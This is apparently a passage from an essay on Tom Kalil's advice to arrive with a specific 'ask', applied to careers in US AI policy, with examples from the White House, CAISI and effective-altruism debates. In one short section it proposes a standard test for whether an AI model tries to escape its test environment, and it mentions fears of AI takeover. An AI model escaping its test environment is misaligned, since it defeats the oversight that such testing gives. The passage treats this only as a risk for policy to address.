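This is sensible advice for a first request, but if very dangerous AI is likely to arrive soon, a training programme may produce its first experienced graduates too late. Someone who expects such AI soon could regret having asked only for measures that nobody objected to. Companies go on releasing models in the meantime, so waiting for more certainty also has consequences.

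For that reason, some advocates would go further and require a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before it releases a model that cost a billion dollars to build. They think this is worthwhile even if nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, because the people who release a model get most of the profit while others bear much of the risk. They also think opponents should have to name a specific downside.

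Opponents can name several drawbacks to even a modest rule. Reviews take time, reviewers may miss the real danger and give false comfort, and large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones. These drawbacks don't settle the argument. It matters more how large they are, and a small trial might help to measure that.

Kalil also said that when scientists disagree about how to reach a goal, a government can fund more than one approach and see which works. It can also choose how broad a bet to make. The nanotechnology programme was a broad bet that materials would have useful new properties at a very small scale, and it didn't put all its money into carbon nanotubes or any other single material. A request for AI safety funding could likewise cover several research directions, including ones whose supporters think the others are mistaken.

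Kalil also likes the idea of tying funding to evidence, with modest amounts for new ideas, medium-sized grants to evaluate the promising ones, and large grants for those that have done well in rigorous tests. This approach suits research and pilot schemes much better than a ban on superintelligence, because you can't ban it in one small region and wait to see what happens elsewhere.

A strong sense of agency can still lead to overconfidence, a danger Kalil himself saw. He told Wiblin and Harris that policymakers find it hard to know whether their actions will push things in the right direction over several years, let alone a hundred. People who think AI could end humanity have a strong motive to act, which may make them less inclined to look for reasons their plan would fail.

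A request can backfire even when the President grants it. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Some advocates believe that winning the order from a Democratic president turned many Republicans against AI safety rules. Others think Republican opposition was never very deep, and the order was useful while it lasted because it got companies and officials used to the idea of safety testing. Both groups could agree that whoever asked for the order should also have planned a second call, to a Republican in Congress.

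## The question as career advice

Kalil shortened his question for people who wanted to work for him, asking only what they wanted to do. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was always more interested in candidates with "at least an initial theory of what they wanted to accomplish". A recruit with a good proposal could work on it full time, while Kalil's staff had to find time for good proposals from visitors.

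Kalil's reason was that, in his experience, people who really want to achieve something work out how to do it, and they keep trying longer than people who mainly want the job or the prestige. He couldn't compete with companies on salary, so he told candidates exactly what people like them had done at the White House and which tools they would have for their own projects. That pitch presumably worked best on someone who had a project. Many of the appointments ended after about a year unless Kalil got them renewed, so he could take a chance on someone.

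### Maya Shankar's proposal

Maya Shankar was finishing a postdoc in decision neuroscience at Stanford when she emailed Kalil with the subject line "Cass Sunstein says I should work for you". When Kalil asked what she wanted to do, she told him about Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which improves government programmes using research on how people make decisions. Much of that research was American, some of it by Sunstein, and she wanted to create a similar team in the United States.

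Kalil hired her. She was still in her late twenties and started with no money, but she set up the Social and Behavioral Sciences Team. She recruited 20 behavioural scientists to the federal government and got them to launch 60 collaborations with departments and agencies. President Obama then signed an executive order that gave the team a formal place in the government.

When she made her proposal, she could say what should exist and why, but by Kalil's account she hadn't yet lined up the agencies, staff or budget. The British team partly made up for this by showing that a government could do such a thing. An "initial theory" therefore requires much less than the eight steps, and a newcomer could reasonably hope to have one.

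The figures cover people, projects and a signature, so we can't tell from them how many of the 60 collaborations improved a programme. Shankar also wasn't a typical applicant. She had been a Rhodes scholar and, before that, a child violin prodigy who worked with Itzhak Perlman. Kalil says he took a risk when he hired her, but many other employers would have hired her too.

### What he told people entering AI policy

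When Wiblin asked in 2019 what advice he had for people in the new field of AI policy, Kalil said they would have more influence under three conditions:

- They have an ask.
- Their suggestion rests on a detailed understanding of what is happening now and what different institutions are capable of.
- Some of the people who inform the decision, make it and carry it out share at least part of their values and their beliefs about the facts.

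You can meet the first two conditions by studying, though some people in AI safety doubted at the time that their field had any plan to offer. The last one depends on who holds the relevant jobs, so you can try to persuade those people or become one of them. Kalil thought somebody should list the key positions in each important area, identify strong candidates and work out how to get them appointed, and that hardly anyone was doing this. He would also ask people already working on an issue what skills they were short of.

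An official needs to share only "part" of your beliefs. One who worries about hackers and has never thought about human extinction may still want better tests of AI models.

### Working back from an ask to a job

You might worry that the auditors AI companies have promised to hire will each invent their own tests, and that some tests will be too easy. Your request might be: "The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes a standard test for whether a model tries to escape from its test environment, so that anyone can see whether an auditor used an easier one." CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is a plausible choice because, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, it already develops methods for testing advanced models, including for loss of control. You would need to check that it isn't already writing this test.

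The next step is to find out who is responsible for the paper. Here it would probably be a technical specialist at CAISI, so the obvious job is on that person's team. But another job may be better, depending on what is delaying the test.

| What is missing | Who has the paper | Job to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A test that works | Researchers outside government | Researcher at a group that evaluates models |
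| People to write the standard | CAISI | Technical specialist, permanent or on loan |
| Money | The Appropriations Committees in Congress | Committee staff |
| A law that makes auditors use the test | A committee that handles AI, such as Senate Commerce | Staff for the committee or one of its members |

You also have to be suited to the work. Technical expertise counts for more in agencies and think tanks than in most congressional offices, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026). Kalil advises talking to people who have held the jobs and asking what they did all day and what they had done before. Some of this information is public, including the careers of DARPA's programme managers.

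One weakness of this method is that an ask can expire before you are hired. Federal agencies often take months to fill a post, and CAISI might publish its test in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to repeat the exercise with several asks and look for a job that comes up more than once. An ask about smuggled AI chips would lead to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. If the bureau needed money for more inspectors, the ask would lead back to the Appropriations Committees, where a staffer could help with both asks.

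### Without a President to call

Most people will never send a president a memo, but Kalil thinks they can still get things done through others. He told Hear This Idea about some Berkeley students who worried that the university's exclusive patent licences made medicines more expensive in poor countries. They had written to the chancellor and heard nothing for a month. Kalil told them to draft the reply they wanted and send it to a particular member of staff, who would edit it and pass it to the person who ran the machine that signed the chancellor's letters. He doesn't say what became of the licences.

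Congress is the easiest part of the federal government for young people to enter. According to the EA Forum's copy of *The US AI policy landscape*, most jobs there require few formal credentials, and strong performers can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The drawbacks are low starting pay, weeks of 60 hours or more, and a range of subjects so wide that you may spend little time on AI.

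People with established careers elsewhere can do what Kalil calls a tour of duty, working in government for a few years and then leaving. He likes such tours because far more people will agree to four years than to forty, and because the people who do them bring current knowledge. They are also impatient, since a one-year delay takes up a quarter of a four-year tour.

One way to arrange a tour is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. As Kalil explained in 2019, the law lets an agency borrow someone for up to four years from a university, a state or local government, or a nonprofit whose charter mentions advising the government. The person must have worked there for at least 90 days, and employees of for-profit companies don't qualify. Kalil recruited a number of his staff this way. He agreed that applicants could bring up the law themselves, since a manager who hasn't heard of it may assume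 that hiring them requires an open competition with 150 candidates.

Fellowships are another way into government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place experts in Congress. Renaissance Philanthropy notes that the sponsoring organisation pays the fellow's stipend, so an office can take on a scientist without paying a salary.

You can also publish a memo without leaving your job. FAS takes proposals from the public through an open call. It advises authors to try to get their idea into a bill or report that the government has to produce every year, though someone inside the government still has to adopt it. A good memo answers Kalil's question in writing and shows employers that you can do so.

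### One more person, or the total effort?

Kalil's question assumes that you have already chosen a problem. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, also considers how to choose one. Many of its members rate problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are, then ask where one more person would make the most difference.

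Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that he admired effective altruism's rigour and its concern for others. But he pictured its advisers sitting behind a desk while people came in one at a time to ask what to do with their lives. They would tell someone who cared about climate change that plenty of people were working on it and that another problem needed them more. Kalil thought the world does far too little about climate change, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and Alzheimer's disease, and he wanted many more people working on all of them. He also thought it was "false exactitude" to claim that one problem scores 30 and another 27. He added that he didn't think he was right and effective altruism was wrong.

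The EA reply is that each of us has only one career. If 10,000 people work on one problem and 100 work on another that is equally serious, a new recruit increases the effort by 0.01 per cent on the first and 1 per cent on the second. Early recruits also tend to take the best opportunities, leaving less for those who follow. Telling the recruit that both efforts are too small doesn't help her choose. EA funders and researchers still reason this way. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety for the research group Rethink Priorities to help find "where the next dollar or FTE [full-time worker] most reduces risk".

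In practice the two views are closer than they sound. Kalil looked for neglected problems too, as his work on asteroids and nanotechnology shows. He thought about total effort because a White House official who starts a research programme changes what hundreds of people work on and has to decide how big the programme should be, while a graduate choosing her first job decides only what she will work on herself.

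His complaint about scores holds when the scores are close. If each of the three ratings could be wrong by a point, a 27 and a 30 could easily change places. Between two problems that close, it would make sense to pick the one where you have something specific to ask for.

### What the careers guides say now

Recent guidance makes little direct use of Kalil's question. 80,000 Hours published the 2019 interview, and the page lists two talks he gave at EA Global, the effective altruism conference, including "Policy Entrepreneurship for EAs". Its landscape guide of November 2025 replaced *Working in US AI policy* (2019) as its most up-to-date analysis, but the guide's five rules of thumb don't mention Kalil or his question. Neither does its summary of February 2026.

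One of the five rules comes close to Kalil's question. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the issue you think most important, working back to the policy tools that might address it, and then to the jobs where people use those tools. A reader who fears that AI systems will take over might settle on mandatory safety evaluations. That is still short of an ask, because it leaves out who would require the evaluations and what document they would have to write to do so.

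The guides also put the ask later in a career than Kalil did. 80,000 Hours tells beginners to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that help in later jobs, and to stay flexible instead of pursuing a narrow goal. You could follow that advice for years without asking anyone for anything. The advice makes sense if nobody can predict which office will matter in five years. But 80,000 Hours also says that people who expect the main decisions on AI to be made within three to five years should focus on AI sooner, and those people have more reason to start with Kalil's question.

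80,000 Hours sends readers who want to know how particular offices work to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free Horizon Institute website with more than 100 guides. Kalil said newcomers needed this institutional knowledge. Some people on the EA Forum also recommend policy entrepreneurship as a career, but they put more weight on newspapers, party politics and public opinion than on finding the right official to call. They argue that experts inside government get little done on issues that voters don't care about.

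80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* also supports Kalil's approach, arguing that implementing ideas is often harder than coming up with them. Its example of what can go wrong is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. Somebody had to notice that the problem had changed and ask for something else. Dickens likewise found that too few people work on getting AI policies implemented. If that is right, a newcomer doesn't need an original idea and could instead turn someone else's into a draft that an official can use.

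### Who the advice suits

Kalil prefers to hire people who arrive with a project, a standard he might not have met himself. He is a generalist who takes up other people's ideas, and he has never had a list of things to accomplish before he retires. He told Wiblin and Harris that some offices want a "utility infielder", a baseball term for a player who can cover several positions. He meant someone with common sense who writes well, gets on with people and can learn a new subject quickly. When asked whether specialists or generalists were in more demand, he had no view.

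He is also frank about his luck. He joined the Dukakis campaign mainly because he lived near its headquarters in Boston. He happened to know about international trade, which the candidates disagreed about, and some of his colleagues later worked for Bill Clinton. People who worked for a losing candidate and never reached the White House don't get asked for career advice as often. Kalil advises people to join a campaign only if they would be all right with losing.

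We also hear more about Kalil's successful hires than about the others. He admits that some didn't work out, but he doesn't say whether they too had arrived with projects. Shankar had an impressive record and a famous name in her subject line, and either might have got her a meeting without a proposal. Kalil concedes that employers use prestigious universities as a shortcut. According to the EA Forum's copy of the landscape guide, 41 per cent of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under President Biden, compared with 21 per cent in Trump's first term.

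Kalil suggests that people with neither a project nor connections offer to work hard on a senior person's project. Young people have time and energy, and many senior people have more projects than they can manage. In return for good work, the senior person vouches for them to others. After a year of this, they may have an ask of their own, or they may find that they would rather help with other people's.
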